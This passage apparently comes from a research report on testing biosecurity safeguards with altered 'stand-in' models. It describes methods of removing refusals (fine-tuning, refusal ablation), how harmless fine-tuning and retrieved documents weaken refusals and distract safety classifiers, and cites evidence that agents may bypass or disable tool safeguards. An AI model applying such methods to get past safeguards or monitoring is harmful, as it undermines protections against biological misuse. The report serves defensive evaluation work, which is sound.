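Other releases have relied on tests of the unaltered model. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card for a small model whose weights Meta published in August 2026. Meta's team found that its biology scores were about average among open-weight models of its size and lower than those of larger ones. On the virology test, for instance, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 percent and the larger Kimi K3 scored 48.0 percent. The card describes no adversarially fine-tuned version. Omitting one may be reasonable for a model this far behind, because an attacker able to fine-tune a model would do better to start from Kimi K3,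 but that argument wouldn't apply to a model that was the strongest open one when it was released.

Testing without compliance training also has a drawback. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, switching off the biology filter left the model's refusal training in place. The model answered nearly all of SecureBio's written questions, but it often refused the tasks that required protein-design software, and SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few attempts it made.

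### Cost and custody

The cost of a fine-tuned stand-in depends heavily on its purpose. Gopal and colleagues made their uncensored Llama-2 for a few hundred dollars, whereas OpenAI imitated an attacker who could spend millions. OpenAI has not published what it spent itself, but Wallace and colleagues write that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model they wanted for comparison, so the work was demanding even for OpenAI. The team also needed specialised data, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, and it had a training system built for the company's own products. An academic group repeating the work would have few of these resources.

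A stand-in's weights must be kept secure once it is built. OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of the training. Neither the paper nor the model card explains how the company stores these weights, who may use them, or whether it has since deleted them. Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model does have a section on weight security, in its account of the launch.

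The benefit of keeping a stand-in secret depends on whether the original model is public. Anyone can now download gpt-oss and remove its refusals, so OpenAI mainly keeps the biology training and the data behind it from attackers by withholding its altered copies. The theft of a stand-in built from a closed model would be more dangerous. The thief would have a strong model that was never public, with hazardous training already added and no external safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copies. The training data needs the same protection because someone who steals it can use it to train another model.

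Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have it. The reviewers of gpt-oss started with much less access. METR received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and had to submit its review to the company for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to the confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's 17 recommendations.

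A developer can also let outsiders question a sensitive model without giving them its weights. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for eight days, and a developer could offer similar access to a stand-in. Testers could probe its answers and refusals but could not retrain it, and they could examine its activations only if the developer provided a way.

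## Did fine-tuning add knowledge or remove refusals?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on hazardous biology texts, and it then gives ten times as many harmful answers as before. The training may have added knowledge the model lacked, in which case the result is evidence about a successor with that knowledge. Or the training may have weakened the model's refusals, so that it now gives information it already contained. In that case the result doesn't predict how the successor will behave, because the successor will get its own refusal training. Both effects can happen at once, and a count of harmful answers doesn't distinguish between them.

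### Accuracy times compliance

The measure in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which multiplies accuracy by compliance rate, at least keeps knowledge and refusals apart until the last step.

FAR.AI measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are generally benign, but they test knowledge close to the hazardous kind. The toolkit records which option (A, B, C or D) the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused if asked to write one. To measure compliance, the toolkit sends the model openly harmful requests, 283 of them about biology, and another language model judges whether each reply complied.

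FAR.AI took both measurements before and after removing the models' refusals. One method was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The table gives the biology results in percent, with products calculated from FAR.AI's rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 57 → 57 | 2 → 58 | 1 → 33 | 32 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 66 → 67 | 3 → 70 | 2 → 47 | 45 |
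| Llama-3, 8B | 73 → 73 | 0 → 73 | 0 → 53 | 53 |
| Llama-3, 70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 78 | 15 → 64 | 49 |
| Llama-3, 405B | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 3 → 68 | 65 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 38 → 23 | −15 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 67 → 67 | 75 → 79 | 50 → 53 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 75 → 75 | 43 → 98 | 32 → 74 | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 81 → 82 | 20 → 95 | 16 → 78 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 92 | 18 → 77 | 60 |

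The gap generally grows with model size, but it dips at the 70B Llama, which already complied with 18 percent of requests. It is negative for the smallest Qwen, which had few refusals to remove and became worse at everything.

In the other nine models, accuracy changed by at most one point. The product can still rise a lot when a model has learned nothing. The 8B Llama went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering 73 percent of them, while its accuracy stayed the same. These results don't show that fine-tuning can't add knowledge, because FAR.AI wasn't trying to teach biology with its 51 examples.

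The toolkit's other removal method is refusal ablation, which needs no training and edits the weights to suppress an activation pattern linked to refusing. It left the quality of answers to trivia questions almost unchanged, while fine-tuning typically lowered it by 10 to 30 percentage points. The multiple-choice scores didn't reflect this loss, so the product may overstate how useful a fine-tuned model's answers are.

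The product has two other weaknesses. Random guessing scores 25 percent on four-option questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge that never refused would still get a product of 25. Multiplying two averages also gives the right result only if the model would be equally accurate on the requests it answers and those it refuses. If it mostly refuses the requests it could answer most accurately, the product is too high.

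### Splitting up the rise

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A model has an accuracy of 50 percent and a compliance rate of 10 percent, so their product is 5 percent. After fine-tuning on hazardous text, its accuracy is 60 percent and its compliance rate is 90 percent, so the product is 54 percent.

| | 10% compliance | 90% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **50% accuracy** | 5 | 45 |
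| **60% accuracy** | 6 | 54 |

Lost refusals alone would have taken the product from 5 to 45, and added knowledge alone would have taken it from 5 to 6. Together they raise it by 49 points:

rise = (old accuracy × gain in compliance) + (old compliance × gain in accuracy) + (gain in accuracy × gain in compliance)

49 = (0.5 × 80) + (0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 80) = 40 + 1 + 8

Removing refusals accounts for 40 points and adding knowledge for 1. The remaining 8 points come from the interaction between the two, in which the model gives new facts in answer to requests it used to refuse.

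Whether to count the interaction as an effect of knowledge depends on what the stand-in represents. If it represents a successor whose refusals hold, the extra knowledge adds one point, from 5 to 6. If it represents a model whose refusals someone has already bypassed, the same knowledge adds nine points, from 45 to 54.

The shares also depend on whether accuracy is corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, the correction lowers accuracies of 50 and 60 percent to about 33 and 47 percent. Lost refusals then explain 69 percent of the rise instead of 82 percent, and the interaction's share grows from 16 to 28 percent.

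### Harmless training weakens refusals too

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can also weaken refusals, which makes it harder to tell added knowledge from lost refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect.

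Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 Alpaca examples, which raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 6 to 75 percent. The same 100 examples did less damage to knowledge, lowering the accuracy of a version trained on science questions from 91 to 77 percent on those questions. Guo and colleagues call such losses mild, but with 5,000 examples the original model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69 to 28 percent, which is close to guessing. More careful training could probably do less damage.

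One gentler method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training on 100 examples with LoRA left the unsafe share at 2 percent, but training on 5,000 raised it to 45 percent. This is a problem for anyone building a stand-in, because adding much knowledge may take a lot of text. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems also substantially weakened the refusals of two models, though less than training on harmful data did.

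The 1,000 harmless examples in FAR.AI's largest set included refusals of harmful requests, but training on them still raised the 8B Llama's compliance rate from 0 to 86 percent and the 405B model's from 3 to 77 percent. But according to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made UltraMedical safer and Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe.

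Guo and colleagues trace the fragility to the last steps of the model's computation. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, at the point where its answer begins, restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing over complying. They argue that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that this no longer leads to a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) supports this with three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. The models complied with most harmful requests, yet probes on their later layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97. A newly fitted activation probe may therefore work well on a stand-in that has mostly stopped refusing.

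### Building all four versions

A before-and-after comparison uses two models, the original and the fine-tuned one. To measure the separate effects of new knowledge and removed refusals instead of calculating them, the experimenter needs a model for each cell of the table above. The two additional models are a helpful-only version without the new knowledge and a version with the new knowledge whose refusals still work.

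Helpful-only versions, with or without added knowledge, are easier to make. Wallace and colleagues worked only with this kind, since their gpt-oss had almost no refusals left when its biology training began. Testing the full safeguard stack requires a knowledgeable model with working refusals, which is much harder to make.

Building it is worthwhile because the 6 in the invented table rests on an assumption, that a model which knows more will refuse just as often. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions and, at the same time, to answer them when a special marker was present that only the developer would control. In different runs, between 30 and 100 percent of the answers in the training data were correct. They then measured how selectively the model refused:

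selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate and comes from one model with unusual training, and higher selectivity may only mean that the model refused fewer benign questions. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume a fixed compliance rate.

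Comparing the four versions can still leave it unclear why refusals changed. If the knowledgeable model complies with 25 percent of requests and the original with 10 percent, the new knowledge may have changed its refusals, or the training may have damaged them regardless of the knowledge it added. Retraining the model until it again complies with only 10 percent would hide any such damage, but also any real effect of the knowledge.

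### A matched model trained on harmless text

The experimenter can separate damage to refusals from added knowledge by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on harmless text from a neighbouring field, the same control as for activation probes. The amount of text, its format and the training settings should match the stand-in's. If this copy's compliance rate rises as much as the stand-in's, the hazardous content probably contributed little to the stand-in's increase.

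FAR.AI's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. For three sizes of Llama, FAR.AI used the same learning rate to fine-tune on 51 harmful examples as on 50 harmless ones. The harmless examples raised biology compliance 57 percent as much as the harmful ones at 1B, 91 percent as much at 3B and 74 percent as much at 405B. More than half of the loss of refusals therefore occurred without any harmful answers in the training data.

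How much fine-tuning on harmless text weakens refusals depends on which text the experimenter picks. Guo and colleagues selected 100 Alpaca examples that should have interfered least with safety training. After fine-tuning on these, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra refusal training gave unsafe answers to 54 percent of harmful requests, compared with 83 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Testing several harmless sets would give a better idea of the range.

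Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with neighbouring fields. When Lee and colleagues mapped questions by the model's activations, 43 percent of the virology questions from MMLU fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous ones. Harmless text that closely matches the hazardous text may therefore teach some of the same knowledge, which would make the stand-in's gain look too small. And if the hazardous text consists of helpful answers to harmful requests, it teaches compliance as well as facts. Harmless text can't teach that compliance, so the difference between the two models is still not purely an effect of knowledge.

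A stand-in and a matched model could also differ by chance, so the experimenter should train several of each. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated earlier fine-tuning attacks on two defences with different random seeds, and this change alone made both defences fail in some runs. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses five runs per condition and adds 350 harmless prompts to catch models that refuse too much. It also warns against counting refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses some refusals by fine-tuned models. In a stand-in test, the experimenter would mistake these missed refusals for ones that fine-tuning had removed.

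### Refusal training applied again

The usual way to get a knowledgeable model with working refusals would be to add the knowledge first and then train the model to refuse again. On plain requests, this retraining can take very few examples. Guo and colleagues needed 10 refusal examples to reduce the share of unsafe replies to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the Alpaca data instead of adding them afterwards. Even with 1,000 refusals, the rate of the most harmful replies was 22 percent, compared with 5.5 percent before fine-tuning.

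A low score on plain requests doesn't show that the repaired refusals would resist a jailbreak as well as the original ones. The repaired refusals may also be too broad. After ordinary refusal training on hazardous biology questions, Lee and colleagues' model refused 97 of 166 virology questions from MMLU, compared with 33 under their own method. Its WMDP biology score fell from 79 to 2 percent, and its average on benign subjects fell from 80 to 48 percent. The test scored written answers and gave no credit for refusals, so someone who saw only the scores might think the model had lost its biology knowledge. The toolkit's comparison of answer probabilities is a useful check here because it doesn't require the model to write an answer.

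*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a different repair: transferring the activation direction associated with refusing from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. The repaired refusals would then come from the developer's training instead of from new examples. Supplying the knowledge in retrieved documents instead of fine-tuning would make the repair unnecessary.

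Neither repair reproduces the successor's refusals. The successor's developer may train refusals with newer methods, on a model that learned its hazardous facts much earlier and alongside everything else. If testers need 100 hours to get past a repaired stand-in, they could need 10 hours or 1,000 for the successor. It is safer to rely on a comparison, in which the experimenter gives the matched model the same repair and checks whether the stand-in's refusals are easier to get past. A consistent difference would suggest that the hazardous training makes refusals harder to maintain, but it wouldn't show how strong the successor's refusals will be.

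### Scoring classifiers apart from refusals

A user who gets no answer can't always tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the request, and Bowen and colleagues call both "refusals". In a stand-in test, the experimenter has to record which layer stopped each request.

In another invented example, an output classifier blocks 95 percent of harmful answers. If the model complies with 10 percent of harmful requests, 0.5 percent of those requests end in a harmful answer that reaches the user. If fine-tuning raises the compliance rate to 90 percent, the share rises to 4.5 percent. The stack then fails nine times as often, although the classifier is as good as before. Scoring the classifier only on the harmful answers it receives gives 95 percent in both cases, so the lost refusals don't affect its score.

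But refusals also affect which answers the classifier receives. A model with working refusals mostly answers requests it fails to recognize as harmful, and those may also be harder for a classifier to judge. Comparing the helpful-only versions with and without added knowledge on the same requests is fairer, because both answer nearly everything. The quality of the writing can still differ. Sharma and colleagues suspected that their classifiers caught poor answers more easily, and fine-tuning often makes answers worse, so the comparison should also include a helpful-only copy of the matched model.

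To measure how often the model's refusals and the classifiers both fail on the same request, the experimenter has to run the knowledgeable model, with its refusals repaired, together with the classifiers. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give the failure rate of the whole stack only if every harmful answer had the same chance of passing the classifiers, and a disguise that gets past the refusals may also get past the classifiers.

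## Is handing the model documents the same test as training it on them?

Giving a model hazardous documents to read, instead of training it on them, preserves the refusal behavior that real users encounter, which fine-tuning can damage. Retrieval also takes little compute, and experimenters can remove the added knowledge by deleting the documents, whereas a fine-tuned copy stays dangerous for as long as it exists.

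Handing the model documents is a different test from training it on them, because the documents put hazardous text in the conversation. Classifiers may read that text, the model may copy it, and its presence can change how often the model refuses. A successor model that had learned the same facts in training would show none of these effects.

### Models that never saw the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried both ways of adding knowledge to models that lacked it. They wanted to know whether an open-weight model is safer if its training data leaves out dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model's data was complete. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 percent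 of the main training set. A weaker version of the filter kept flagged documents in the last stage of training if a small classifier classified them as harmless.

On WMDP's biology questions in fill-in-the-blank form, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about subjects close to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

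The fine-tuning text was only about 0.05 percent the size of the original training data, far less than the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. They expect the main limit to be good data, since WMDP alone cost over 200,000 dollars to make. A developer building a stand-in would also have trouble getting good data.

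Giving the filtered models documents immediately restored the missing ability. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. The team could prevent this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's activations when they represent a forbidden topic.

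If a developer has filtered hazardous biology out of a model, documents may therefore supply knowledge that fine-tuning can't easily add. But the ability they restored here was narrow. The team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer by finding the right sentence. The models had also had no instruction training, so the experiment couldn't test how documents affect refusals.

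### Copying an answer and knowing it

A model that has learned a field can combine facts from many sources and answer follow-up questions that no single document covers, while a model that relies on a document may fail when a question goes beyond it. A retrieval stand-in can therefore match the successor on questions its documents cover but do much worse on related questions they don't.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) measured how much the choice of documents matters. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means supplying a model with retrieved text.) They asked five open models 346 harmful questions, using Wikipedia articles as the documents. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer.

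| Model | No documents | Articles including the answer | Articles on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

When the documents contained the answer, the models gave it roughly three to six times as often. But articles that lacked the answer made three of the models less accurate than with no documents, and unrelated articles made all five less accurate. The models often replied that the documents didn't contain the information, even when they could have answered from memory. A stand-in given badly chosen documents can therefore look less knowledgeable than the model it came from.

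These replies also distort the compliance rate, because a simple count includes "I can't find that" as a refusal, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort refusals by whether the model was unwilling to answer or lacked the information, and its labels matched human labels 85 percent of the time. A stand-in test needs the same distinction, since a successor that knows the answer would refuse only if it was unwilling to give it.

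### How documents change refusals

Relevant documents can also make a model more willing to answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

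Hazardous content in the paragraphs explains little of this rise. Only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and when the set was harmless, Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe answer 7.9 percent of the time. In some of these cases the model used harmless information in a harmful way, and in others it drew on its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. With retrieval, as with fine-tuning, a rise in harmful answers may therefore come from knowledge the model already had.

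Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, traced the effect mainly to the topic of the retrieved page. They gave eight open models web pages along with harmful requests and scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant page and 1.72 when the page was off topic. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in those replies were often absent from the page, and the models refused again when the researchers masked topic-specific words.

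How the model receives the page also matters. The average was 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the request, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page in a harmless turn before receiving the harmful request. Loading the documents first can reduce the effect but doesn't remove it.

The studies disagree about whether harmless documents on the right topic make models less safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, these documents left the rate of harmful answers near or below its starting level for three of the five models, but raised it slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen. Both studies found that irrelevant text doesn't make models less safe, so the length of the added text alone probably doesn't cause the loss of safety, at least for documents of this size. This is evidence against the claim in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) that the loss of safety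 is largely independent of what the model retrieves.

Yu and colleagues also compared adding retrieval to a model with removing its refusals. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 percent without retrieval, 68 percent with Wikipedia and 55 percent with a web search agent. An uncensored version, with its refusals removed, refused 6 percent without retrieval. Across the tests of harmful requests, every open model with retrieval still refused more often than its uncensored version, though sometimes only slightly. The paper's description of retrieval as lowering refusals to "uncensored levels" therefore fits its tests of social bias better than its tests of harmful requests.

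Most of these models are small, and the effect seems weaker in the well-defended models a developer would test. In An and colleagues' study, harmless documents raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Nawal and colleagues found that cautionary pages moved GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, compared with 0.45 for the open models. However, the pages moved two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61 points.

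If the stand-in represents a successor that has learned more, this loosening of refusals is an error that makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. If the successor will answer with the help of a search engine, the test should include the loosening. In either case, the experimenter can estimate it by giving the same model harmless documents on the same topic. The further rise in harmful answers when the documents contain the answer is a better measure of what the hazardous text adds.

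Documents can also make refusals harder to get past. An and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B comply with requests it had refused. Most of the strings stopped working once the model also had retrieved documents. Getting past the refusals of a stand-in that uses retrieved documents may therefore be harder or easier than getting past those of a successor that needs no documents.

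### Classifiers that read the documents

Classifiers that see the documents may block a request because of them, and the extra material may also distract them from a harmful request.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the distraction by giving five models acting as safety classifiers 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average, and 72 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged the same answers with and without the passages, 8.4 percent of verdicts changed. In a sample of 150 that the researchers checked by hand, 64 percent of the changes were for the worse. Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

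Retrieved pages can trigger a block even when the request is neutral. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, blocked 86.1 percent of cases when given a harmful request together with the retrieved page. It still blocked 35.0 percent when they replaced the request with a neutral one to summarise the page. A tester who lets the classifier see the pages could therefore credit it with blocks that it wouldn't make if the knowledge were in the model's weights.

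Even when the documents are hidden from an output classifier, the model's answers may contain sentences copied from a scientific paper, whereas a successor would explain the same facts in its own words and at the user's level. Copied text could be easier or harder to catch than the successor's wording. The experimenter can measure how much each answer overlaps with the documents and score the classifier separately on rephrased answers.

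### Adding tools instead of text

Many current models can use software as well as search. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for such agents, observes that this lets a model carry out whole tasks, which question-and-answer tests don't cover. The software includes biological tools that can, for example, predict a protein's structure or estimate the effect of changing the protein. These tools give the model new results to work with instead of an answer to copy.

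*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with and without six such tools. The models proposed changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios, and the researchers scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so no one had to make the proteins. The score is roughly how many standard deviations a proposal lies above the average measured change. It rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with tools and up to four rounds of revision.

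The share of proposals in the most hazardous tenth rose only from 21.4 to 23.5 percent, though Wang and colleagues call this a significant increase in risk. The extra rounds may explain some of the gain. The team ran a version with the same number of rounds and no tools, but its results were too noisy to separate the effect of the rounds from that of the tools.

Knowing biology and operating the tools are separate skills. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a 2026 SecureBio paper by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, divided a dual-use protein-design project into a planning task and eight further steps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.92 out of 1 on interpreting the results of a structure-prediction tool, ahead of human experts at 0.70. Even with web search, it scored only 0.55 on a step that required detailed knowledge of the protein and 0.30 on devising a design strategy. It was the only model to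 complete every step at least once in ten attempts. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 3 percent chance of completing all eight steps in a row, even if it starts each one with the correct results of the previous step.

The best score on the step that required detailed knowledge was 0.89, from gpt-oss-120b, which hardly used its search tool and seems to have answered from memory. The same model scored 0.00 and 0.05 on the two steps that depended most on handling biological tools or their results. So search didn't fully make up for missing parametric knowledge, and a model that had the knowledge could still be bad at using tools. These results come from one project and a few models, but they are a reason not to treat giving a model documents and training it on them as interchangeable tests.

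Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task, which Cai and colleagues attribute to content filtering. Safeguards can therefore stop this kind of work, but a test that ends at the first request doesn't show what monitoring would detect later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends separate monitoring for agents, because the signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access instead of appearing in one exchange. It also cites experiments by the research organisation RAND suggesting that agents may bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. Testing either point requires a stand-in that can do more than answer questions.

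### Which successor each stand-in resembles

| | Fine-tuned on hazardous text | Given hazardous documents | Given search or biological tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | Training may have damaged them, so the result needs a matched model | The deployed refusals, though relevant documents may weaken them | The deployed refusals, tested on tasks as well as questions |
| **Input classifiers** | Same result as the original model on single requests | Same, if the documents are hidden; otherwise they may trigger or distract the classifier | Same for the first request; tool results can have the same effects as documents |
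| **Output classifiers** | Tests new material in the model's own words | Tests new material that the model may have copied | Tests only what reaches the answer, while the hazard may be in code or files |
| **Monitoring** | Tests follow-up questions, with no searches to detect | Less realistic, because the experimenter has already found the documents | Tests whether monitoring can follow searches, tool calls and code |
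| **Closest successor** | One that has learned more | One with a better search tool or library | One with better tools |

A real successor will probably know more and have better tools, and the combination can defeat safeguards that withstand either change alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models with circuit breaking resisted fine-tuning and documents when each was used separately. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the documents, none of the defences worked.

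## How can a stand-in be matched to a model that does not exist yet?

Whether experimenters add knowledge by fine-tuning or by retrieval, they have to decide how much to add. A stand-in that knows too little shows nothing about the successor, and one that knows too much may lead a developer to reject safeguards that would have held. Calibration means setting the stand-in to the level that the developer expects of the successor. It takes four steps:

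1. Project how much the successor will know.
2. Choose tests that measure this knowledge.
3. Alter the current model until it reaches the projected scores.
4. Check that it also scores as expected on tests that played no part in its training.

### Projecting the successor's level

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, recommends forecasting a planned model's dangerous capabilities from "proxy models". These are deployed models with similar capabilities and, unlike stand-ins, have no knowledge added to them. The draft advises developers to favour proxies that many people have used and studied, to collect evidence of how people misuse them and how well the safeguards work, and to consider much weaker and much stronger models too. The forecast becomes less certain the more the proxy differs from the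 planned model. NIST also warns that the amount of training data, computing power and parameters is an imprecise guide to what a model will be able to do.

A simple forecast of a future model's biology scores can be far off. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 35 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and that o3, released about four months later, scored 44 percent. A straight line through those two scores reaches 71 percent a year after o3, but a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested at about that time scored 52.0 percent.

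A forecast would have been wrong in the other direction, too low, on World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 percent and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, so OpenAI's models seemed to have stopped improving. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* then reported a score of 68 percent for the next model. A careful forecaster would use more than two or three scores, but new tests often have few earlier results.

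Trends in general capability offer a longer record. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) observed that trends in other fields seemed to line up with those in biology. SecureBio has since published a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its biology tests using the same method as the general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. A developer could compare the two indices to see how closely capability in biology has followed general capability.

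Even if the indices move together, one hazard can depart from the trend. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. A stand-in that matched the earlier forecast would have been too weak to represent these models.

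### Finding tests that still tell models apart

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely raises their scores. Two models can then get the same score even though one is much more capable, so a stand-in's matching score is weak evidence that it is as capable as the model it represents.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined how eight companies tested their models. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common public sets were WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks that includes ProtocolQA. By June 2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench.

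Ho and Berg also doubted that either test measured the right thing. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, perhaps because the test was designed for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge. In ProtocolQA, models must find errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

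Anthropic (2026) took a similar view of its own tests when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. This ambiguity is a particular problem for calibrating a stand-in, because the successor will be in the range where the quick tests give the least information.

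Models have more room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test. Many of its 322 questions include images, and a model must select every correct statement to get credit. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on the questions they had answered. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54 percent in 2026.

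The expert baseline used to be a useful reference point for these scores, because a model that did worse than virologists was probably not a serious risk. It is much less useful for a successor, because current models already beat every expert tested. A developer can still say that the successor should score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but has no human score for judging what a rise from 54 to 65 percent would mean.

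The test's format also matters. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model had to pick a single correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. The nine-point difference appeared only when SecureBio required the models to pick every correct answer. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, although its questions also differed slightly. Anyone using that version to turn o1 into a stand-in for o3 would have concluded that o1 needed no added knowledge.

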